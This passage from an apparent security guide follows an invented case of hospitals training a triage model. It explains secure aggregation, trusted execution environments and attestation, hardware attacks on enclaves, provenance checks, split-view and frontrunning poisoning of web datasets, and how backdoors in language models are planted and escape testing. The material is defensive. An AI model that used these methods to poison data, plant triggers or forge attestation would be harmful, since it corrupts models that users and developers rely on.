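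The scheme breaks if a participant drops out. If hospital C's connection fails after the masks are agreed, the coordinator adds 19 and 3 and gets 22, though the two remaining updates sum to 12. The extra 10 comes from masks that C's masked update would have cancelled. Practical protocols let the remaining participants jointly reveal the missing masks, which adds messages and more ways to fail.

Publishing only the total also gives each participant less privacy when there are only three. If hospitals A and B share their values with each other, they can subtract their 5 and 7 from 21 and learn that C sent 9. With hundreds of participants, nearly all of them would have to collude to isolate one participant's value.

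Hiding individual updates makes data poisoning harder to detect, because the coordinator can no longer look for an update that differs sharply from the others. Suppose hospital C, or an intruder there, sends 90 instead of 9. Masking turns the 90 into 80, and since the masks are random, 80 is no more suspicious than −1. The coordinator sees a total of 102 where it might have expected something near 21, but cannot tell who caused the jump. A patient attacker would send 12, which would raise the total too little to notice.

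Participants can attach a cryptographic proof that their update lies within an agreed range. This blocks the 90 but not the 12, and it takes extra computing. The hospitals can also test the combined model on messages they have kept back, though this may reveal a problem without identifying its source.

### Trusted execution environments

Federated learning keeps the data at home. A TEE allows it to travel, and tries to keep it unreadable on someone else's computer.

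A cloud training provider's computers normally hold data in readable form while processing it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that this exposes the data to the operator and to anyone with physical access to the server. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the operator's software never has.

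Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX much easier to use than SGX, but it requires the customer to trust an entire operating system inside the protected area, while SGX requires trust in only a small library. None of these covers graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in machine learning. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100 generation, that encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU.

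A customer can't see any of this from outside, so the hardware has to provide signed evidence, called attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

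NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure for a company protecting its model. A hospital could protect its messages in the same way:

1. The hospital encrypts the messages and keeps the key on its own key server, with a list of the software and hardware allowed to receive it.
2. The cloud trainer starts the protected virtual machine, and the processor hashes each layer of software as it loads. These hashes are the measurements.
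3. The hospital's server sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The virtual machine returns a signed report containing the measurements, the state of the GPU and the nonce.
5. The hospital's server checks the report. If everything matches, it sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected machine.
6. The machine decrypts the messages in protected memory and starts training.

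The whole arrangement depends on step 5. Before releasing the key, the hospital should check that:

- the signature leads back to the manufacturer through valid certificates that nobody has revoked;
- the report contains the nonce just sent, since otherwise an attacker could replay an old report;
- every measurement matches the approved software;
- the firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) is up to date, and debugging access is off;
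- the GPU is in confidential mode, and its evidence belongs to the same machine as the processor's;
- the processor is one that the hospital knows to be in a secure building.

A measurement is a hash, which is of little use to the hospital unless it knows what produced it. *Double Blind Evals* solves this with reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and get an identical file with an identical hash. Without them, a customer knows that the machine is running some fixed program but not which one. Somebody also has to read the source code, because a training program that copies every message into a log file will still pass attestation if it is the program the hospital approved.

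NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists ways to test the checks before real data arrives. The operator changes the software image, alters the launch settings, turns off the GPU's confidential mode or lets a certificate expire, and each time the key server must refuse to release the key. The first successful release should use a harmless sample key. These tests are worth insisting on because valid reports alone can't reveal a key server that approves everything.

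### What the protection costs

Published measurements on GPUs differ by more than a factor of ten. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two language models on a Google Cloud machine in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Chrapek and colleagues also tested an H100, and Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200.

| Hardware and task | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
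| H100, inference | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 on Google Cloud, inference at a fixed request rate | 15–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| B200, inference with tuned software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, inference with standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower speed. Dividing by the normal speed, as is usual, gives 15.0% and 17.5%. Their figures are still useful for budgeting the extra capacity needed to make up the loss, and the researchers suggest reserving 15–25% more to begin with. The larger model also took about 28% longer to start its answer.

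Most of the variation in the slowdown comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU computes about as fast in confidential mode, but each command sent to it takes around 12 millionths of a second longer. One popular program for running models sends about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which adds some 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of that delay. Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt them.

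Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so the 1–3% is best read as what a specialist can achieve. In the cloud test, Wang and colleagues left one security feature, Secure Boot, switched off, so a fully secured machine might perform differently.

GPUs aren't always necessary. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on ordinary Intel processors and lost less than 10% of throughput in most set-ups, but spreading a model over two processors raised the loss to 12–24%. A document-search system feeding a language model lost about 7%.

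### Attacks on the hardware

The NSA and its partners recommended secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, in May 2025. Researchers published three cheap ways to break them within the next six months.

All three attacks exploit the same weakness. Memory modules sit in slots outside the processor, so someone with physical access to the server can tap the wires that carry data to them. TEEs encrypt this data, but on current servers the same value written to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) trace this to a trade-off between encryption strength and memory size. Earlier SGX chips for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel weakened the encryption to protect a terabyte.

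| Attack | Affected systems | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to the motherboard and a device costing under €50 |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Access to the server, equipment costing under $1,000 and control of the operating system |
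| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | Administrator control of the server, but no physical access |

The WireTap attack uses a device placed between the processor and a memory module to record encrypted values, which the attacker compares with a dictionary built from known values. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM instead interferes with the signals between processor and memory so that protected data can be reached through a different address. KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with colleagues at the University of Birmingham, says attackers might reach the motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance, and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

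TEE.fail extended the listening method to DDR5, the memory in the newest servers. Chuang and colleagues stole an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. This does more damage than exposing the data on one server, because an attacker with the key can sign a report for any computer, including one with no protection, and the customer's key server will approve it. The researchers also passed off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as coming from their own and ran GPU jobs without any TEE. The list of checks above therefore ties the GPU's evidence to the processor's, and Intel also recommends attesting the two together.

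The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as exposing flaws in their products. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering. It said its documentation had stated this since 2021 and that it would not issue a vulnerability number, but it pointed to an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the later attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any fix because the design does not cover physical attacks. Intel has told the researchers that no software update can change the encryption on existing chips.

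Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves ought to stop attackers who have physical access. This is a fair criticism of how companies sell enclaves, since a common claim is that customers no longer need to trust the cloud provider, when in practice they still do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes commercial confidential computing as a joint product, in which the chip maker supplies the isolation and the cloud company guards the building. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory, though attacks that left no trace could have gone unreported.

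The 2026 attack is more worrying in that it works remotely. AMD's processors derive their signing keys by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, and newer firmware receives a value from earlier in the chain of hashes. Hashing can't be reversed, so old firmware can't compute the keys of newer versions, but anyone who has the seed can compute them all. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, loaded old, vulnerable firmware onto an EPYC Milan processor, ran their own code on its security chip and extracted the seed. They could then forge reports showing any firmware version.

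An intruder with an administrator's stolen password might be able to do the same, and a TEE is supposed to keep out exactly that kind of intruder. AMD said the seed extraction required no action because it depends on a vulnerability the company had already disclosed. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Milan, AMD's first chip generation with SEV-SNP, and a customer can refuse attestation reports from those chips.

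A more general defence is to accept reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure buildings. A forged report still carries the identity of the processor whose key the attacker stole, so the list blocks keys stolen anywhere else. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify which processor certificates are theirs.

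A TEE leaks some information even when nobody has broken it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the data but exposes some details of the commands and their timing. In the example of the invented hospitals, an observer might learn how many messages arrive at night and roughly how long they are, which is a minor leak compared with exposing the text.

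### Services that run models in TEEs

Cloud companies rent out the hardware, but the best-known model services have not built it into their products. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google offers confidential virtual machines, but customers who use Gemini through its cloud platform cannot request one. Amazon has its own enclaves but does not offer them through Bedrock, its model service. Anthropic and OpenAI document no confidential inference. *Beyond Training* considers the hardware ready for production and estimates that providers could adapt their services within two to three years if a regulator required it.

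Two consumer services, Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing, run AI features on attested servers, and the user's device checks the attestation before sending any data. These services serve the companies' own apps, so a hospital can't use them to run a model of its choice. Smaller providers sell attested hosting that allows this. Chuang and colleagues used forged attestation to break the guarantees of a chat service built with Phala Network's dstack, a set of tools for such hosting.

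A hospital that wants confidential inference today would probably rent a machine with a trusted execution environment (TEE) and install an open model on it. Confidentiality is harder to achieve through a reseller, which can read the hospital's messages if it decrypts them before forwarding them to the TEE. To prevent this, the hospital has to encrypt each message so that only a key held inside the TEE can decrypt it, and the attestation report has to link that key to the TEE.

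### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware. If the hospital encrypts 5 and 7, the supplier can add the two encrypted numbers without decrypting them, producing an encrypted 12 that only the hospital can read. Models consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle a supplier could run a whole model this way without ever holding a readable message or the decryption key, and someone tapping the memory would find nothing useful.

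Homomorphic encryption is slow. Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead at up to 10,000 times and note that even small image-recognition models take minutes per image. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, an urgency rating that normally takes half a second would take 83 minutes. Homomorphic encryption on its own also doesn't prove that the supplier ran the right model, so it protects against theft but not tampering.

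Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several parties, none of which sees the whole input. The pairwise masks described earlier are a simple case that handles only addition. To multiply, the parties have to exchange messages at every step, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for each word. PUMA, a 2023 paper on one such system, reports taking about five minutes to generate each word or word fragment with a model of seven billion weights. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be much faster to compete with a TEE. Privacy also fails if enough of the parties collude. The NSA and its partners recommend the technique for training and inference, but warn that privacy-preserving methods in general can require too much computation.

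Both techniques suit small calculations better, such as adding up updates or counting how many patients two hospitals share.

### A choice for the invented hospitals

For training, the invented hospitals should probably choose a TEE, with masked messages inside it and the keys on a server of their own.

Labelling comes first, and the only way to protect the data at this stage is to send less of it. The labelling firm gets messages with random codes, age bands and masked names. It returns the labels to the hospitals and no longer passes a full file to the developer. The storage company still holds the labelling firm's copy, but anyone who stole it would have to work out who the patients are. The hospitals then match the labels to the messages, encrypt the training set and send it directly to the cloud trainer.

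Federated learning would keep the messages at each hospital, but it suits this group badly. The hospitals have already agreed to pool their data, so they don't need to buy three sets of training computers to keep it separate. Secure aggregation hides little with only three participants, and it would make false labels, the second-ranked risk on the hospitals' list, harder to trace. Federated learning would become the better choice if one hospital's lawyers forbade pooling or if fifty more hospitals joined.

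The extra computing time is manageable. At the 10–13% that Asad and Grunseid measured, a 20-hour training run would take 22 to 23 hours. The greater inconvenience for the developer is that its engineers can no longer browse the data. The hospitals could give them 500 heavily masked messages for writing and debugging the training program, then read the finished source code before adding the program's measurement to the approved list.

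The physical attacks remain possible. To limit them, the hospitals should require a cloud trainer that runs its own guarded data centres, accept reports only from listed processors and refuse EPYC Milan chips. An intruder with a stolen password, the attacker they ranked first, would then find only encrypted files at the storage company. To read the training set on the cloud trainer's machines, someone would normally have to enter the building and tamper with the right server during training.

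New messages still go through the reseller once the model is in use. Until the reseller can forward them to an attested machine without opening them, the hospitals should remove names and record numbers from every prompt and attach only the earlier messages needed for the rating.

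## Checking data that comes from other organisations

A trusted execution environment would keep the invented hospitals' messages private during training, but it would not stop the model from learning from false labels. The hospitals therefore have to check each delivery of data before anyone trains a model on it.

### The intake procedure

An organisation that receives outside data can work through six steps:

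1. Hold the delivery apart, in storage that the training program cannot read.
2. Verify the hash and the signature.
3. Compare the provenance record with the contract and with the file itself.
4. Inspect the content.
5. Sign the accepted version with the organisation's own key.
6. Log every later change.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Holding apart | Nothing, but a bad delivery cannot reach the model in the meantime | Everything about the data |
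| Hash | The file is the same as when someone computed the hash | Whether the file was clean then |
| Signature | Someone with the supplier's private key approved the file | Whether that person was honest, or had stolen the key |
| Provenance record | What the supplier claims to have done | Whether the claim is true |
| Inspection | The sampled records look right to the recipient | The records that nobody sampled |
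| Own signature | This is the version the recipient accepted | Mistakes in the inspection |
| Log | Who changed the data after acceptance | Anything that happened earlier |

Files can carry malicious code, so the machine that opens them should have no access to anything else. The supplier's public key should come through a separate channel, such as the meeting where both sides sign the contract. If the key arrives in the same email as the data, an intruder who controls the supplier's email account can replace both.

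A dataset may consist of thousands of files. The supplier can list each file's hash in a manifest and sign only the manifest, so that one signature covers every file and a mismatch identifies the file that changed. Mismatches often have innocent causes, such as someone re-saving a spreadsheet. The recipient should still ask for a new copy, because the check is useless if staff get used to ignoring mismatches.

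The NSA and its partners want the recipient to sign the dataset on arrival and to store every permanent alteration, such as a cropped image, as a new entry with a note of what changed. They also recommend verifying the database again whenever a training run opens it. If that check fails, the team should stop the training and audit the whole database.

For the log, the agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

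hash of this entry = hash(text of this entry + hash of the previous entry)

If somebody rewrites entry 3 of the log, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so someone outside that administrator's control has to keep a copy of the latest hash. In the invented case, each hospital could send its latest hash to the other two every evening. The log should hold hashes and descriptions rather than the messages themselves, which the hospitals will eventually have to delete.

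### Choosing a signing key

A digital signature is secure only if it is hard to work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. For example, a toy key might have the product 187 and the public exponent 7. Anyone who discovers that 187 = 11 × 17 can compute (11 − 1) × (17 − 1) = 160. The private exponent is then 23, because 7 × 23 = 161, which is one more than 160. An attacker who has the private exponent can sign any file as the supplier.

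Real keys use far larger primes, but the minimum safe size keeps growing. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis factored on 19 September with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second record in 16 days and that the work ran on idle graphics processors.

A standard rough formula for the work needed to factor a number N is:

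work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this estimate, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, so an organisation with a large data centre could do it. Breaking a 2048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number.

Attackers can also forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes one such attack, which is practical against 1024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents had cut the cost of both forging signatures and factoring keys at 1024 bits.

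McPherrin (2026) points out in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that public websites abandoned 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago. Such keys are more likely to survive in private systems, such as a labelling firm's old upload script, so the hospitals should ask every supplier what type and length of key it uses.

Moving to 2048-bit keys would have been enough until recently. Kovacs still described those keys as secure, but on 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The US government has called for a faster move to those standards, and both companies plan to finish their own move by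 mid-2027.

The hospitals are setting up a new system, so they have little reason to start with RSA. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data. NIST's main signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and Anthropic has also found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that this attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already impractical. But the group expects improvements, and it recommends using the highest available security level, combining schemes with different foundations, and building systems in which a scheme is easy to replace.

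This advice is easy to follow for datasets. The supplier can sign each manifest with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a hash-based NIST standard, and the recipient accepts the delivery only if both signatures verify. At the highest security level, the two signatures can fit in about 35 kilobytes, which would be a burden if added to every web page but is negligible for a dataset.

Someone who breaks a supplier's key in 2030 could also sign a false file and date it 2026. The recipient's log protects against this because its 2026 entry contains the hash of the genuine file.

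### What a provenance record should contain

Outside data can change without anyone tampering with it. Cesarano and Monperrus give the examples of a vendor that alters its cleaning procedure and a web crawler that handles duplicates differently. Such a change enters the next dataset unnoticed unless the recipient recorded the state of the source when it collected the data. Settings in the recipient's own software can also change the data. For example, a new rule for retrying failed downloads may alter which records enter the training set.

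For a batch of labels, a useful record would include:

- the hash of the messages that the firm received;
- the version of the labelling instructions;
- a code for the labeller who set each label, and the date;
- the rule for settling disagreements between labellers;
- every later processing step, with the program that carried it out.

Tools such as DVC and lakeFS store fixed snapshots of a dataset, so an organisation can record exactly which version it used to train a model.

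Several formats exist for exchanging this kind of information. They serve different purposes, so a supplier that offers one may not provide what the others do.

| Tool | What it covers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signing | A signed manifest of all the files in a model | How the developer trained the model |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | An inventory of components, including models and datasets | Whether the inventory is complete |
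| Content credentials | The origin and edits of a picture, recording or other media file | Whether the content is true |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | A dataset's source, history and permitted uses | Whether the supplier described them honestly |

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a folder, so the same method would work for a dataset. A signer can use an ordinary key or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to a login and records it in a public log. Because the log is public, a hospital that doesn't want to reveal its suppliers would probably prefer its own key. Anyone relying on Sigstore should ask which signature algorithm it uses, since it was built around elliptic curves, which are not post-quantum.

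SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for software bills of materials. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added sections for AI and datasets in 2024. The SPDX dataset section has fields for how the data was collected and preprocessed, its known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information. The G7 countries' cyber agencies published a shared outline of a bill of materials for AI in 2025. These inventories are most useful after a dataset is found to be poisoned, because organisations can search them to check whether they used it.

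The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published the first full version of its provenance standards in 2024. The standards include information about the permitted uses of data, which matters to the hypothetical hospitals because their patients' messages should not end up in a model for another client.

Content credentials would help the hospitals less, because they suit photographs and recordings and the training set is text. The NSA and its partners note that, even for images, credentials provide context but can't establish whether the content is true. Many genuine pictures have no credentials, so discarding everything without them would also remove good data.

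The weakness of all these records is that a signature shows only who wrote them. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, two established frameworks for signed build records, shift trust from the file to whoever vouches for it. An attacker who controls a training cluster can produce a poisoned model with a valid record.

The researchers propose separating the steps that give the same result every time from those that don't. Cleaning a file and converting its format are usually repeatable. If the hypothetical developer claims to have removed duplicates with a certain program, the hospitals can run that program on their own copy and compare hashes. Training isn't repeatable, so they can't check it this way.

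### One batch of labels

In the invented case, the labelling firm returns the hospitals' 200,000 labels in ten batches. The fourth batch contains 20,000 rows, each with a message code, a label and a labeller code. The hospitals do not know that one labeller has marked 30 urgent chest-pain messages as "routine".

The file goes into separate storage. Its hash matches the one in the manifest and both signatures verify, so it is the file the firm approved. The provenance record lists 12 labellers, but the file contains 13 labeller codes. The firm explains that a freelancer covered for someone on holiday, and sends a corrected record with a new signature.

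A short program then checks that there are 20,000 different message codes, that the hospitals sent all of them, and that every label is "urgent", "soon" or "routine". The share of urgent messages is close to that of earlier batches, as expected, because 30 labels make up only 0.15% of the file.

Next, nurses relabel some of the messages without seeing the firm's answers. If they take 300 at random, the chance of including at least one of the 30 false labels is:

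1 − (1 − 30/20,000)^300 ≈ 36%

Even then, they would probably find only one, and it would look like an honest mistake. It is more effective to sample subjects on which a wrong "routine" would be dangerous. Suppose 400 messages in the batch mention chest pain, and the nurses check 60 of those. The chance of finding at least one false label becomes:

1 − (340/400 × 339/399 × … × 311/371) ≈ 99%

On average they would find four or five, with a fifth of the work. In this example they find five, all with the same labeller code. Five plain emergencies marked "routine" by one person need an explanation, which could still be carelessness or a misread instruction.

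The hospitals set aside all 1,700 labels by that person and check the person's work in the three earlier batches. They examine the remaining 18,300 rows and accept them. The file now differs from the one the firm signed, so the hospitals sign the new version themselves and log the removal. The program verifies the hospitals' signature at the start of training.

The firm's signature was valid throughout. It did not prevent the false labels, but it stops the firm from claiming later that somebody altered the file in transit. That will matter when the two sides argue about who pays for the relabelling.

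If the firm itself were dishonest, it could spread the false labels over all 13 codes. The nurses would still find about five errors, because their check doesn't depend on anything the firm wrote, but they couldn't tell which rows to keep and would have to reject the batch. The firm could also target a subject that the nurses never sample, such as the side effects of one drug. To make that harder, the hospitals should keep the list of sampled subjects secret and vary it between batches. Checking ten subjects at a minute per message would take about ten hours of nursing time per batch.

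### Datasets that point to the open web

The hospitals know who labelled their messages, but the developer's general language model probably learned from web pages by millions of strangers, which nobody can put through the same intake check. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to place chosen material in such collections of web pages.

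#### Split-view poisoning

Many image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, because the maintainers can't store or republish the pictures. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. Meanwhile, some of the domain names expire. An attacker buys an expired domain and puts a different picture at the old address, so users download an image that the maintainer never saw. The caption stays the same, so the attacker chooses domains whose captions suit the attack.

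At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For another collection, COYO-700M, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% on the day of its release, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its maintainers spent gathering the addresses. Even such small shares can be enough for an attack. In a simulated attack on LAION-400M, 1,000 altered images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

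To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets. They recorded the requests these domains received and returned only error messages. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for past attacks in two datasets and found none. The closest they found to an attack was a domain whose new owner served advertisements.

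Publishing a hash of each original image with the list stops the attack, because the downloading program can discard any image that doesn't match. The hash must be computed from the image itself. One version of LAION-5B came with hashes of only the address and caption, which would still match after an attacker had replaced the image.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they recorded. But three large collections released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. Two older face datasets had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

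Requiring an exact hash match throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-saved most of the images that no longer matched. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

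#### Frontrunning

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and publishes complete copies, called snapshots, twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before the snapshot stays in that copy permanently.

The attacker has to know when the snapshot program will reach a particular article. The program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the previous snapshot gave a good prediction:

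expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

If the program reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes into the last snapshot and the new one starts at 02:00, it should reach that article at about 11:20. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict this time to within an hour, and about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these two findings, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison.

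The researchers calculated this figure without making any edits to test it. The calculation does not account for blocks on suspicious accounts or limits on how fast one person can edit, and the researchers doubt that anyone could reach such a figure. But it also allows only one attempt per article, and a patient attacker could try again at the next snapshot.

Hashes can't reveal a bad edit made to a Wikipedia article before a snapshot, because the snapshot's hash already includes the edit. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them, given an average review time of 2.5 hours. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Of the bad edits that editors eventually caught in the researchers' data, 50% were undone within five minutes and 90% within a day.

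Wikipedia's parent organisation acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners still described Wikipedia's snapshots as taken at known times, and called both attacks viable threats to anyone using web data. A developer can get some protection without waiting for Wikipedia to act, by holding each snapshot for a week and then removing any text that editors have reverted in that time.

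#### Freshly crawled pages

| Check | Split-view poisoning | Frontrunning | Newly crawled pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original content | Stops it, but discards harmless changes | No help | No earlier version to compare |
| Random order or delayed release | No help | Stops most of it | No editors to catch bad pages |
| Agreement between many websites | Raises the cost | Raises the cost | Raises the cost |

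A crawler can hash a page when it first downloads it, but the page might have been malicious from the start. A later change to the page is weak evidence of an attack, because honest owners also rewrite their pages completely.

The remaining option is to check whether websites agree. A developer might accept a caption for a picture only if many unrelated websites use it, so that an attacker has to control many sites instead of one. But this rule discards rare but accurate material, and an attacker can set up dozens of sites that look unrelated. The NSA and its partners recommend the method, but they describe filtering web data as a best effort and advise organisations that can't examine such datasets properly not to use them yet.

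The invented hospitals can't follow that advice completely, because their developer starts from a general model that somebody else trained. The agencies suggest asking for a formal certificate that the model's training data contained no known compromised material. A supplier can easily sign this, because it covers only material already known to be compromised. The hospitals would learn more by asking the supplier which web collections it used, whether its download program discarded images and pages that failed their hash checks, and what its filters caught when someone deliberately planted bad examples.

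## Why poisoned training data can pass normal tests

Some false labels will get past the hypothetical hospitals' intake checks, and the web pages used to train the developer's general model never went through those checks. The last chance to catch the damage is in the finished model. Developers usually judge a model by its average accuracy on examples it hasn't seen, which is almost useless for detecting a backdoor.

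### How a model learns a backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Smith and Ingram reproduce a 2017 example in which an image model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign if the stop sign has a yellow square on it.

A much simplified version of the invented hospitals' model shows how this happens. It gives every phrase a weight, adds up the weights of the phrases in a message, and turns the sum into a probability:

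chance of "urgent" = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum of weights))

During training, each message changes the weight of every phrase in it by the same amount:

change in weight = step size × (label − predicted chance)

The label is 1 for "urgent" and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the weight for "chest pain" has reached 4, which gives a 98% chance of "urgent". A dishonest labeller now marks as "routine" a few dozen chest-pain messages that also happen to contain the words "green folder". The model gets these messages badly wrong at first, so training lowers both weights. Hundreds of honestly labelled chest-pain messages push "chest pain" back up. Hardly any of them mention a green folder, so almost nothing pushes that weight back, and it keeps falling until the model rates the poisoned messages as the labeller wants. If it ends at −8, the results are:

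| Message contains | Sum of weights | Chance of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| "chest pain" | 4 | 98% |
| "chest pain" and "green folder" | −4 | 2% |

Messages without a green folder get the same ratings as before. A real language model has billions of weights and can respond to word order, topic or style, so its triggers can be much subtler than a fixed phrase. Training still pushes it to change its behaviour when the trigger is present and behave as before when it is absent.

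### Why the test score stays high

A test can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger is in it. If the trigger occurs in one input per million, the chance that a test set of 10,000 inputs contains none is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 99%

The hypothetical hospitals' 5,000 test messages would have a 99.5% chance of not containing the trigger. The hospitals would need about three million messages for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the model were 94% accurate, the one wrong answer the trigger caused would be among about 180,000 ordinary mistakes.

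An attacker who uses a rare trigger has to get it into the input somehow. Users may type an everyday phrase themselves, but this means it can also set off the backdoor by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured this trade-off in models with backdoors that send stored data to an attacker. Triggers made of two or three everyday words worked more than 96% of the time on average, and went off in at most 0.3% of 5,000 ordinary queries. The models lost less than 1% on a standard benchmark. At an accidental rate of 0.3%, a 5,000-message test would contain about 15 strange answers, which a team might notice if it read the model's individual errors, but not if it looked only at the average.

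Reading the training data is no easier. If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, the chance of finding at least one among 1,000 picked at random is:

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 2.5%

A reader would have to read about 28,000 documents to have an even chance of coming across a poisoned one, which would take more than 460 hours at a minute per document. The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which is easy if it ends in gibberish and hard if it looks like an ordinary technical note.

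### How much poison a model needs

The figure of 250 comes from the largest experiment on poisoned pre-training so far, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the general assumption among researchers that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text.

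The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb. Among these, the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or two billion weights, received either half or double that amount per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters from the start of a genuine document, then a made-up tag as the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until it saw the tag and then produce gibberish.

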